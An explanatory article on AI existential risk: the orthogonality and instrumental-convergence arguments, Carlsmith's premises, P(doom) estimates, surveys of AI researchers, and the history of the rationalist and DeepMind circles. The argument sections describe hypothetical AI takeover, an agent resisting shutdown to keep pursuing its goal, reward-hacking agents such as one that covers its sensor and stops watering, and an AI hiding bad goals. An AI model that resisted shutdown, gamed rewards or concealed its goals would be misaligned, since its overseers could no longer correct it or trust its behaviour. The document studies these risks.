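# Why AI researchers believe, or do not believe, that AI could cause human extinction: the writings, the communities and the press

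## Existential risk from AI and the groups that discuss it

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI systems will cause human extinction or leave humanity permanently unable to decide its own future. People who study and build AI disagree unusually widely about this risk. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of such a catastrophe at 99%, and Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, who puts it at effectively zero. For years, mostly specialists debated the risk. By September 2026, lawmakers, investors and millions of ordinary people had joined them, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

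### What counts as an existential risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard definition of an existential risk in *Existential Risks* (2002). It is a risk that could either wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom sorted risks by how many people they threaten (one person, a local group or all of humankind) and by whether the victims could recover. Existential risks threaten all of humankind and allow no recovery. A stolen car is a personal loss that its owner gets over, a recession is a local one that the country recovers from, and a genocide is a local one that its victims cannot recover from.

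The second half of that definition covers futures in which people are still alive. Bostrom called sudden extinctions "bangs", and used "crunches" for futures in which human life continues but permanently loses the chance to develop into something greater. He listed "badly programmed superintelligence" among the bangs. A superintelligence is a machine that far outperforms people at nearly every mental task. In his example, someone asks the machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked.

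Recent warnings often concern an AI takeover, which people might survive. Paul Christiano lectured on the subject in Toronto in November 2026. He helped invent the method of training language models on human feedback and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In *Driverless* (2026), the journalist Paul Wells quotes Christiano's definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots", and anyone who wanted to stop them would do no better than one person trying to stop the US military. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during a takeover. Even if nobody did, he would count the end of human self-determination as a terrible outcome.

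Whether something counts as an existential risk depends on what people know at the time. Bostrom counted the first atomic bomb test as one because some people then feared it might ignite the atmosphere, although physicists have since ruled that out. Likewise, someone could reasonably call AI an existential risk today even if the catastrophe they fear later turns out to have been impossible.

### The core argument

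The argument for existential risk from AI starts with the claim that AI systems may become far better than people at planning, research, persuasion and most other work that gives people control over the world. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, adds that companies will probably build such systems as agents, meaning systems that have goals and beliefs about the world and act on both. Companies can make money from an agent that carries out long plans unaided, because it can replace human labour. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down.

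In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) proposed the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. A system could have a great deal of that skill and care only about counting the grains of sand on a beach. The thesis does not imply that such a system is likely, but it does mean that nobody can rely on an intelligent machine to work out what is right and then do it.

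The next step is instrumental convergence, the idea that some things help with almost any goal, such as staying switched on, getting resources and stopping others from changing the goal. An agent that wants to fetch coffee cannot do so after someone has shut it down, so it has a reason to avoid shutdown even if it places no value on its own existence. A toy case shows why this applies to most goals, not just harmful ones. Suppose that shutdown leads to one outcome, while staying on lets the agent choose among nine others. An observer who knows nothing about the agent's goals should treat each of the ten outcomes as equally likely to be its favourite, so the chance that it prefers to stay on is nine in ten.

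Alignment is the unsolved task of giving such systems the intended goals, or, as Tarsney roughly puts it, of making sure that artificial agents want what we want them to want. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, collects several small failures that show why this is difficult, although he doubts the argument as a whole. Developers reward a system for something they can measure, which may differ from what they care about. One agent, rewarded for keeping the number of visibly dry tomatoes low, learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering. A system may also learn a goal that works in training but fails elsewhere. Another agent, trained to open chests with keys, learned to pursue the keys for their own sake, and it collected them and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful.

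The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has written out the whole chain as six premises, which Thorstad sets out in roughly this form. By 2070:

1. It will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
3. Aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some of the misaligned agents will seek power over humans in high-impact ways.
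5. This will grow into the disempowerment of all humanity.
6. That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith makes each premise conditional on the ones before it, so a person's probability for the conclusion is the product of the probabilities they give the six premises. Moderate disagreements about the premises can therefore produce a large disagreement about the conclusion. Someone who gives every premise 90% arrives at about 53%, while someone who gives every premise 60% arrives at about 5%.

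Critics have disputed nearly every premise. Thorstad objects to using instrumental convergence to support the third and fourth. He argues that even if power would help an agent reach its goals, the agent may not pursue it, let alone pursue it so far that humanity permanently loses control. Money would help Thorstad with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. He thinks language models already have a fair grasp of such competing values. He gave GPT-4o, a now-old OpenAI model, the sole aim of curing cancer quickly and asked whether it would infect every human with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and explained why. A chatbot's answer is weak evidence about how a far more capable agent would act, and Thorstad grants that a system with bad goals would have reason to hide them.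 His stronger point seems to be that the known examples of learned goals going wrong come mostly from very simple systems, and that none comes close to the scale the argument needs.

Tarsney defends part of what Thorstad attacks. In Tarsney's formal model, which picks an agent's goals at random, power is useful for most goals. But he also proves that in many situations nobody can rank the agent's options by power without knowing what the agent wants, so instrumental convergence often predicts little. It predicts more about an agent with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, which is the case people worry about. Even so, Tarsney is unsure how much weight the full argument deserves, because alignment may turn out not to be very hard. Much of the dispute depends on how hard it is, since an unwanted default tendency matters much less if developers can reliably train it out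 of a system before they release it.

### What a P(doom) measures

P(doom) is a person's stated probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. The term started as shorthand on internet forums around 2009 and became widely known in 2023. The number means little unless the speaker specifies the event and the time span. Christiano, for example, has given several different probabilities.

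| Date | Event | Time span and conditions | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | AI takeover | No limit stated | 22% |
| 2023 | Most humans die, from any cause | Within 10 years of building powerful AI | 20% |
| 2023 | Humanity irreversibly damages its future | Within 10 years of building powerful AI | 46% |
| November 2026 | AI takeover | Next year | About 10% |
| November 2026 | AI takeover | Next 3 years, if development goes as fast as possible | About 50% |

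In 2023 Paul Christiano put the chance of most people dying at 20% and the chance of a ruined future at 46%. The second figure was higher because he thought there was a good chance of bad futures in which most people live. Either could correctly be reported as his "P(doom)". He also warned that the numbers changed from day to day and told readers to treat them as having half a significant figure.

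The two figures from November 2026, given a week apart, look inconsistent at first. A steady 10% a year adds up to about 27% over three years, well short of a coin flip. The difference is mostly in the conditions. The coin flip assumed that development continues as rapidly as possible, and Christiano hoped that governments would slow it down. For the coming year, too, he put the risk at "significantly more than" 10% if developers race ahead without precautions. He also said that much of the three-year risk lay beyond the first year. (He was giving his own views and not the OpenAI board's, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports.)

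Similar numbers from different people can mislead in the same way. Axios reported in September 2026 that Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. His number is close to Christiano's, but Christiano's covers only one year and an event that people might survive.

### The groups

AI researchers here means people who publish or work in machine learning and related fields, whatever they think of the risk. Many of them do not know the argument above in any detail. Field surveyed 111 people with machine learning training or experience, most of them academics, and 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it. (The abstract says that only 21% had heard of the term, which does not match the detailed results.) For the alignment problem, the figure was 33%. These numbers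 are rough, because only about one in ten of the people Field contacted replied. Field also found that answers clustered into two outlooks, with some respondents seeing AI as a tool that people can always switch off and others seeing future AI as an agent that may resist. The first group knew less about alignment research, but that alone does not establish whether learning about the research makes people worry or worry leads them to learn about it.

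The AI safety community is made up of people and organisations working to prevent catastrophe from advanced AI. It includes technical teams at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as nonprofits, academic centres and government institutes. Its technical members are also AI researchers, so it is misleading to describe the dispute as one between AI researchers and the safety community. Christiano, for instance, led alignment work at OpenAI, then headed safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, and now runs a research nonprofit.

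The rationalist community grew up around LessWrong, a website that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009, and a few related blogs. Its members want to reason better and draw heavily on probability theory and research into cognitive bias. They began discussing the danger from superintelligence early. Many of them live in the San Francisco Bay Area, close to the AI companies.

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. It took its name in 2011 and grew partly out of charity evaluation. Its causes include global health and animal welfare as well as existential risk, so an effective altruist may spend a whole career working on poverty and have no firm opinion about AI.

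Longtermism is the view that protecting the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time, and people can hold it without joining a group. The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord, both prominent in EA, are among its best-known defenders. Longtermists have a special reason to care about extinction, because it would prevent every later generation from existing, but people don't have to be longtermists to fear AI on the timescales now under discussion. Christiano told his Toronto audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room, which gives anyone who believes it a selfish reason to worry.

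AI ethics researchers study the present harms of AI, such as bias, surveillance and labour conditions. Many are AI researchers by training. Some of them, including the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, are among the sharpest critics of the rationalists and effective altruists, and have coined labels for the whole cluster of related groups.

Rationalists and effective altruists overlap heavily, though some people in each movement want nothing to do with the other, and the AI safety community has roots in both. Many people who fear the risk belong to none of these movements. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, whom Thorstad lists among the pioneers who have voiced concern, became known for mainstream AI research. The discussion has also reached the public. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling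 with our lives", the post drew over 110 million views. The movements are far too small to account for an audience of that size, though viewing the post doesn't imply agreeing with it.

### Four separate questions

Arguments about these groups often confuse questions that need different evidence. Surveys can measure what AI researchers believe, though the results depend on who replies and how the question defines the catastrophe. It is harder to find out why they believe it. A LessWrong reader with a high P(doom) may have been persuaded by an essay there, may have sought out the site because they were already worried, or may trust friends who worry.

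How people who believe AI could cause human extinction are described depends partly on who is describing them. One journalist may write "doomer" and another "AI safety researcher" about the same person, leaving readers with different impressions. Whether AI could kill or permanently disempower everyone is a separate question, which depends on how capable the systems become and how hard they are to align. Someone who knew exactly how Hubinger or LeCun came to their views would still have to look into both.

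## What AI researchers say when asked about extinction

Fear of extinction looks common among AI researchers in one large survey and rare in another. In the first, from October 2023, the median respondent put the chance that AI causes human extinction, or something about as bad, at 5%. In the second, from the summer of 2024, only about 3% of researchers named existential risk as the one thing that most worried them about AI.

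People use the word "concern" for four kinds of survey answer. Respondents may estimate a probability, say whether they agree with a statement (for example, that researchers should worry about catastrophic risks), pick the harms that trouble them from a list, or write their biggest worry in a blank box. The same person can give extinction a fairly high probability, agree that researchers should take it seriously, tick it on a list, and still write "misinformation" in the blank box.

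### Surveys that ask for a probability

For *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom sent a questionnaire to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. Respondents gave about a one in three chance that high-level machine intelligence would turn out "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity. This figure is not a P(doom), because many bad outcomes fall well short of extinction.

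The best-known probabilities come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, led in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The 2023 wave ran from 5 to 24 October. The team wrote to about 20,000 people, everyone they could find contact details for who had recently published at one of five leading AI conferences or in one journal. They paid people to take part, and 2,778 did, or 15%, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace's 2025 defence of the survey's methods. The 2022 wave covered only two of the conferences and drew 738 replies.

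Each respondent in 2023 got the first question below and one of the other three, which the team assigned at random.

| What the question asked about | Median answer |
| --- | --- |
| "Extremely bad outcomes (e.g. human extinction)" from high-level machine intelligence | 5% |
| Future AI advances causing extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity | 5% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 5% |
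| The same, caused by human inability to control advanced AI | 10% |

The last row is odd because the narrower question, about losing control of AI, got a higher median answer than the broader one. Losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Different people answered the two versions, so nobody contradicted themselves. Perhaps mentioning loss of control brings a particular story to mind and makes it seem more likely. The gap between the versions is as large as the 5% itself, so "5 to 10%" is a safer summary than "5%".

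The medians also don't show how widely respondents disagreed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the mean answer to the second question in the table as 16.2%, more than three times the median, because a minority gave very high numbers. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

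Many of the people giving these numbers were optimists. In the same survey, 68% thought that good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones. Of these, 48%, or about a third of all respondents, still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

The median for "extremely bad outcomes" was 5% in all three waves. This is surprising, because researchers changed their minds a great deal about timing. In 2022 they gave a 50% chance that machines could outperform people at every task by 2060, and a year later they gave the same chance for 2047. Their view of the danger may not depend much on when the machines arrive. Or "5%" may be a round number people use for "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out", in which case the median could stay the same while the underlying worry grew.

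AI Impacts doesn't seem to have published any survey results newer than those from 2023. Grace's team ran a fourth wave in 2024, and Grace wrote in October 2025 that the results were coming soon, but the AI Impacts blog still listed none in January 2026. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) compares 241 AI models' answers to the survey's question with the human answers from 2023. The standard figure for what AI researchers believe is therefore three years old and predates most of the systems people now argue about.

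### Surveys that ask for the biggest worry

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London thought that forecasts hide much of what researchers care about, so for *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026) they asked an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

The survey team drew its sample from people who had posted papers in four AI-related categories of the preprint site arXiv between January 2020 and February 2024. The team emailed 99,516 of these people, chosen at random, and offered no payment. Between 20 June and 22 July 2024, 7,595 people started the survey and 5,318 finished it. The team analysed responses from the 4,260 who finished and also ticked a consent box, 4.3% of those invited. About three quarters of these respondents worked at universities or research organisations.

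Of these, 3,718 people wrote something in the box. The team sorted the answers by hand into 51 categories, with up to three per answer. About 126 people (3.4%) gave answers that fell under existential risk. The most common category was malicious use (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%).

The 3.4% depends partly on where the team drew the lines between categories. They counted "alignment and control" (4.0%) and disempowerment (1.0%) separately, though one answer in the latter was about the "eventual disempowerment of humans", which the AI Impacts question might well cover. Adding both categories to the 3.4%, along with "advanced AI" (2.0%) and unspecified safety fears (1.6%), gives 12% at most. The share of people whose main worry was existential must be lower, because some answers fell into several categories and others had little to do with catastrophe.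 One person in the alignment category worried about relying on AI for high-stakes decisions without knowing whether it shares our interests, a concern that could apply to a system for approving loans.

Merging categories also increases the share of answers about misuse. Nearly 25% of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use, so existential risk would come well behind misuse on any reasonable sorting, even if its exact share is uncertain. Karanam, the project's main coder, grants in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that subjective judgement shaped the categories and that 3% isn't the full story, but still considers the figure a clear corrective to media hype about extinction.

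Some of the disagreement may come from differing views on whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people in all areas, is inevitable. About half of the respondents (51%) agreed that it is, and 24% disagreed. Among those who thought it inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. The second group worried much more about hype (10% compared with 2%). This is only a correlation, and respondents decided for themselves what AGI meant. Still, it would make sense for people who think such systems will never arrive to worry little about them.

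Like the AI Impacts results, these answers are getting old. Tech Brew (2025) pointed out that the fieldwork came before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Some of the people who named hype as their main worry in mid-2024 may have a different one now.

### Why 5% and 3% do not conflict

Suppose that 100 researchers all think that AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction and that criminals are certain to misuse it. Their median answer on the first survey would be 5%, but none of them would name extinction first on the second, because they would all write "misuse".

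Now replace three of the 100 with people who put extinction at 60% and worry about it more than anything else. The median is still 5%. The share naming extinction first rises to 3%, and the mean probability rises to about 6.7%. This invented group already matches the two headline results. (It doesn't match the real mean of 16.2%, which requires many more people with high estimates.)

The AI Impacts survey has some direct evidence that people combine these views. Its respondents' median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5%, and more than half of them also thought that AI worsening misinformation, strengthening authoritarian control and increasing inequality each deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern. Their worries therefore overlap a good deal with those that the UCL team found.

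It is harder to say whether someone who really believed in a 5% chance of extinction would put something else first. A 5% chance of eight billion deaths is 400 million expected deaths, and it is hard to see misinformation or lost jobs doing as much harm. Respondents may have thought the catastrophe was decades away, imagined humans losing power without many deaths, or named the harms they could already see. The least flattering explanation is that many had never considered the number before the survey and wouldn't act on it afterwards.

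Some evidence supports that last explanation. Only about 10% of AI Impacts' respondents said they were particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. But neither team asked the same people both questions, so nobody can tell from these surveys how many researchers give extinction a 5% chance and rank it below other worries, or what they would say if someone pointed out the arithmetic.

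### Agreement, lists and general attitudes

In the UCL survey, 87% of researchers thought that AI's benefits outweigh or roughly equal its risks, while 9% thought that the risks are greater. In a survey of the British public, the figures were 57% and 28%. The 87% figure is weak evidence of what researchers think about extinction. It combines people who see a clear net benefit with people who see an even balance, and the AI Impacts results show that someone can expect a good outcome while giving disaster a one in twenty chance.

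When UCL's respondents picked harms from a list, their top three were disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime, the same three the British public had chosen. The respondents could pick only harms that were on the list, which came from a survey written for the general public.

O'Donovan and colleagues summarise three of the smaller or less directly relevant surveys. In the first, Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025) surveyed 2,352 AI scientists, with a response rate of about 8%, and grouped them by how much risk and how much benefit they saw in AI. The largest group, 41% of the scientists, saw a lot of both, compared with 21% of the public. Another 21% of the scientists were simply positive, compared with 4% of the public. If two in five AI scientists see high risks and high benefits, asking only whether they are "worried" or "optimistic" will misdescribe a large part of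 the field.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, surveyed 475 people for a panel report in 2025. Of these, 76% thought that scaling up the methods of the time was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This bears on the first premise of the argument for existential risk, that powerful AI agents are possible and affordable, but it doesn't measure how dangerous respondents thought AI would be. Companies have also improved those methods a great deal since the survey. In the same survey, 77% prioritized designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing AGI directly.

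The Pew Research Center's 2025 survey of 1,013 AI experts found that they were more optimistic than the public about AI's effects, but that both groups wanted more regulation.

Asking researchers whether they agree with a statement tends to produce larger numbers than any of these. In Field's small survey, 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Researchers could agree with that even if they put the risk at one in a thousand, or if they have no estimate and simply think that engineers should care about safety.

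In the most recent survey, from November 2026, more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most capable AI systems, according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026). This is some evidence that serious unease now extends well beyond a small group of campaigners. But the result can't be converted into a probability of extinction. Researchers might want a slowdown because of cyberattacks or unemployment, and someone with a P(doom) of 20% might oppose one because they expect less careful developers to take the lead.

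### Should surveys ask for forecasts at all?

O'Donovan and colleagues object to the AI Impacts survey for reasons that better sampling wouldn't fix. They argue that it treats researchers as though their work gave them privileged knowledge of the future, and that respondents can't describe the risk in their own way when asked for the probability of one particular catastrophe. They also think a set of probabilities reveals very little about how uncertain researchers are or how much they differ, and they note that the organisation behind the survey focuses on existential risk. Their alternative draws on a prediction from the sociology of technology that the people closest to a technology will be less sure about it than people one step away.

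The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich objected to some of the survey's questions, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. They told respondents to assume that someone will eventually build a machine that can outperform people at every task, which not every researcher accepts. Dietterich thought that almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion. Another researcher, Tim van Erven, took part in the survey and later regretted it.

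Dietterich is right about the question on "extremely bad outcomes". Someone who thinks that such machines have a 50% chance of ever existing, and a 10% chance of causing disaster if they do, would answer 10% even though their overall estimate is 5%. But the other three questions in the table are about "future AI advances" or "future advanced AI systems" and don't assume that such machines will exist. Their medians were 5%, 5% and 10%, so the assumption can't explain the headline figure.

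Grace answers several criticisms of the survey in the AI Impacts FAQ. One is that researchers who disapprove of a focus on existential risk might drop out partway, leaving the more worried ones. Grace replies that half of the respondents answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction. Grace accepts that the forecasts are unreliable and says people should treat them as rough estimates. Grace still thinks they are worth having, because governments must bet on some guess about the future anyway, and because people have often claimed that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction.

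The second reason is more convincing. Sincere estimates are enough to refute the claim that nobody in AI worries about extinction, even if they are inaccurate. But a government using them to decide how much to spend on preventing extinction would need them to reflect the actual risk.

Grace also concedes that most of the questions ask about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and that some respondents wrote in that they had outcomes other than extinction in mind. Press reports could easily overlook this, but it means the data don't support the literal claim that researchers see a 5% chance of human extinction. Their estimate for everyone dying could be much lower.

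Other parts of the same survey show how much wording can change researchers' answers. The team asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every *occupation*. The forecasts for a 50% chance were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, though the two sound like nearly the same event. On the question about tasks, people who named a year for a given probability expected machines to reach this point in 17 years, while people who gave a probability for a given year expected it in 34. Since small changes in a question can shift answers by decades, the difference between a 5% and a 10% chance of extinction doesn't mean much.

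The largest wording effect comes from an experiment that Karger and colleagues reported in 2023. They gave one group of respondents examples of unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked for the probability of extinction in the form "1 in X". This group's answers were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than answers to the ordinary question. A drop of exactly six orders would turn 5% into 1 in 20 million.

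If researchers would do the same, their "5%" might be little more than the smallest number that feels natural in a box marked with a percentage sign. Grace doubts this. Someone who believes the chance is one in a million and wants to write a whole number would presumably write 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents also gave 10% or 50%, which can't plausibly be attempts at a tiny number. And researchers who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave similar or somewhat higher estimates than those who hadn't, although more thought ought to reduce rounding errors. Grace knew of no other experiment that had found the effect.

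Those replies are reasonable, especially the one about the high answers. The experiment also changed two things at once, because the lightning example may itself have pulled people towards very small numbers. The results suggest that many people have no settled estimate and that their answers depend heavily on how the question is asked, but they don't show that the respondents' real estimate was one in millions. The same doubt applies, to some extent, to a median of 5% among researchers who have barely considered the subject.

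### Who replies

Only a small minority of the people contacted for each of the two large surveys responded. About 15% started the AI Impacts survey and 14% reached the end, compared with 7.6% and 5.3% for the UCL survey. AI Impacts' rates were two to three times higher, probably in part because it paid people and sent many reminders. Grace compares response rates of 15% for AI Impacts and 4% for UCL, which isn't quite fair because the 15% counts everyone who entered any answer, while the 4% counts only the finished surveys that the UCL team kept.

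People who already worry about extinction may be more likely to answer a survey about it. AI Impacts tried to prevent this by describing the topic in its invitation only as "the future of AI progress". Of those who began the survey, 95% reached the final page, so few can have quit on reaching the questions about extinction.

Grace's best evidence against selection bias comes from respondents who had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines, and had discussed the subject a few times at most. They are unlikely to have taken the survey out of concern about it. Their median estimate for extinction or similar disempowerment was also 5%, so it is hard to believe that an influx of worried safety researchers produced the result.

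It doesn't deal with bias from the other direction. Researchers who find the whole subject silly may delete any email about the future of AI, and there is no way to tell from the remaining answers how many did. In 2024 the team invited people who had declined to explain why. Only 12 did, far too few to measure anything, and two of them said they wanted to prevent the consequences they expected from such research. If all of the missing 85% would have answered "zero", the true median would be zero. Nobody thinks that is likely, but the case against it rests on judgements about who ignores emails.

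The team checked some known differences between groups, and these partly offset each other. Women replied at about two thirds of the average rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who did their first degree in Asia also replied less often than average and gave higher estimates of the risk. The UCL team acknowledges that people who choose to answer such a survey are unlikely to represent the field perfectly.

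A much more selective sample shows how strongly selection can affect the results. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the organisers asked their audience a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a mean answer of 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among AI researchers, and a median between 40% and 60%. The changed wording and the two years or more between the surveys may explain part of the gap, but most of it probably comes from the kind of person who attends such an event. Neither of the large surveys of researchers resembles this one.

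Both surveys found respondents through published papers, so they may also miss many of the people who know the newest systems best. Companies now do much of the most advanced work, but more than three quarters of UCL's respondents worked at universities or research organisations. The gap may be growing, as O'Donovan and colleagues expect commercial secrecy to make the people who do this work harder to reach.

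### Prominent researchers and petitions

The public mostly hears from individuals whose estimates are much higher than the survey medians. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of human extinction at about 50%, without giving a time span. Klainerman also cites a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reports that Paul Christiano warned in September 2026 of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". By November, Christiano was calling the risk of a takeover within three years high.

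None of these figures shows what AI researchers in general believe. News outlets have a reason to report a startling estimate and little reason to report a machine learning lecturer's estimate of 2%. People also become well known on this subject partly because they hold strong views about it, which is as true of LeCun, whose estimate is near zero, as of Irving, whose estimate is 50%. O'Donovan and colleagues complained, in a passage quoted by Tech Brew, that "the loud voices of a few powerful people" drown out the range of opinion among researchers. Their own results support this, at least for the summer of 2024.

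Being more typical does not make the median respondent a better guide to the risk. Most people in these samples work on other problems, and many had hardly thought about extinction before taking the survey, whereas Christiano has spent years on it. The surveys are better evidence of how common the belief is, but a reader judging whether it is true may learn more from the reasons Christiano and LeCun give than from either man's estimate or the median.

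Petitions are even harder to interpret. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that becomes necessary. The number of signatures is striking, given that the signatories' employers are racing to build the technology. But the count leaves out anyone who read the statement and declined to sign, and a signatory could think extinction very unlikely and still want a way to slow development.

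## The writings and the researchers they reached

An email from 2015 is better evidence of what its author believed in 2015 than their testimony in 2026. People forget, and the founders of AI companies have reasons, some of them legal, to tell a flattering story about why they started. Several founders left records from the time, which researchers can use to trace how fear of AI catastrophe spread from small mailing lists to the laboratories. These records are stronger evidence that someone knew an argument than that it changed their mind.

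### From mailing lists to LessWrong

The idea started among computer scientists. *The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015), a profile of Nick Bostrom, quotes Alan Turing's 1951 view that people should at some point "expect the machines to take control". I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing, later argued that a machine smarter than any person could design even better machines, causing an "intelligence explosion". When their early programs failed at everyday tasks, AI researchers largely dropped such questions, and outsiders took them up.

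Many of the outsiders met in an online discussion group that the Extropy Institute ran from California. The Extropians were libertarian transhumanists who hoped technology would free humans from disease and even death, and they wanted someone to build superintelligence to help achieve this. Bostrom joined them in 1996 as a graduate student in London. Eliezer Yudkowsky was also a member, and around 2000 he started his own mailing list, SL4, for people who already took smarter-than-human machines seriously. In 2000 he also co-founded the Singularity Institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It at first aimed to speed up the arrival of such machines but turned to their dangers within a few years.

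Bostrom's early papers put the mailing lists' concerns into academic form. In the 1990s he argued that people would build superior artificial minds if they could guarantee the minds would never do harm, and probably even if they couldn't. His 2002 paper gave the definition of existential risk that later writers used. Khatchadourian reports that the audience for Bostrom's early work on superintelligence was mostly other transhumanists, so the work probably influenced few AI researchers directly.

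Starting in 2006, Yudkowsky wrote hundreds of essays, first for the blog Overcoming Bias and then for LessWrong. Most were about how to reason well. In those about AI, he argued that human values are complicated, and that a future run by a machine without them would contain almost nothing worth having. He also argued that the village idiot and Einstein are very close together on the scale of possible minds. If so, AI could seem unimpressive until shortly before it overtook everyone.

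In 2010 Eliezer Yudkowsky began publishing a novel online, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, which pointed its readers to LessWrong. In a 2013 survey of 1,636 LessWrong readers, a quarter had discovered the site through the story. The figure doesn't show how many of those readers worked in AI or came to fear it.

There is firmer evidence that Yudkowsky's ideas reached the mainstream of the field. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig discussed his proposals for "friendly" AI in the 2009 edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, their undergraduate textbook used at universities around the world.

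Some AI developers knew the argument well and rejected it. Ben Goertzel, who advised the Singularity Institute and was trying to build a general AI, explained why in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010). He had written about his project shortly before, and people influenced by the institute had attacked it in the comments.

### Shane Legg and DeepMind

The early views and connections of Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, are unusually well documented. He had worked for Goertzel around 2000, and the Singularity Institute later awarded him a $10,000 prize for his research. On Halloween 2009 he lectured to about 50 people at a transhumanist meeting in London. Wood (2009) described the talk two days later in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*. Legg expected that by the early 2020s many groups would be building brain-like general AI. Some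 would run nearly human-level programs on the biggest supercomputers, and superintelligence might then appear suddenly, with unpredictable results. His last slide predicted "no practical theory of Friendly AI" by then. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, a blog post from the same year, Legg gave 2025 as the most likely date for roughly human-level AI and 2028 as his average estimate.

The next year Legg helped found a company to build it. His other writing from 2009 explains why. As he understood it, the Singularity Institute wanted one centrally coordinated project to produce a provably safe design, and he thought this would almost certainly fail. He preferred an organisation that backed several promising teams, developed general ideas about safety in the background, and concentrated on safety once a team made serious progress. In 2011 he called AI his "number 1 risk for this century". His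 estimate of the chance that it would cause human extinction within about a year of human-level AI was "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%". He also doubted that anyone could make such a machine safe before they understood how it would work.

Legg therefore shared the fear before he started the company, but he rejected the institute's remedy. The source of his fear is less clear. He knew the institute's work, but he had also written a doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence. He has since said that Ray Kurzweil's optimistic book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) first convinced him that human-level AI was coming.

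His co-founder Demis Hassabis was "never part of the Singularity crowd", according to Sebastian Mallaby, who is quoted in a *Book review* of *The Infinity Machine*, his history of DeepMind. But Hassabis shared the assumption that AI would be safest if a single group built it, and he imagined elite scientists working together in a secluded research centre.

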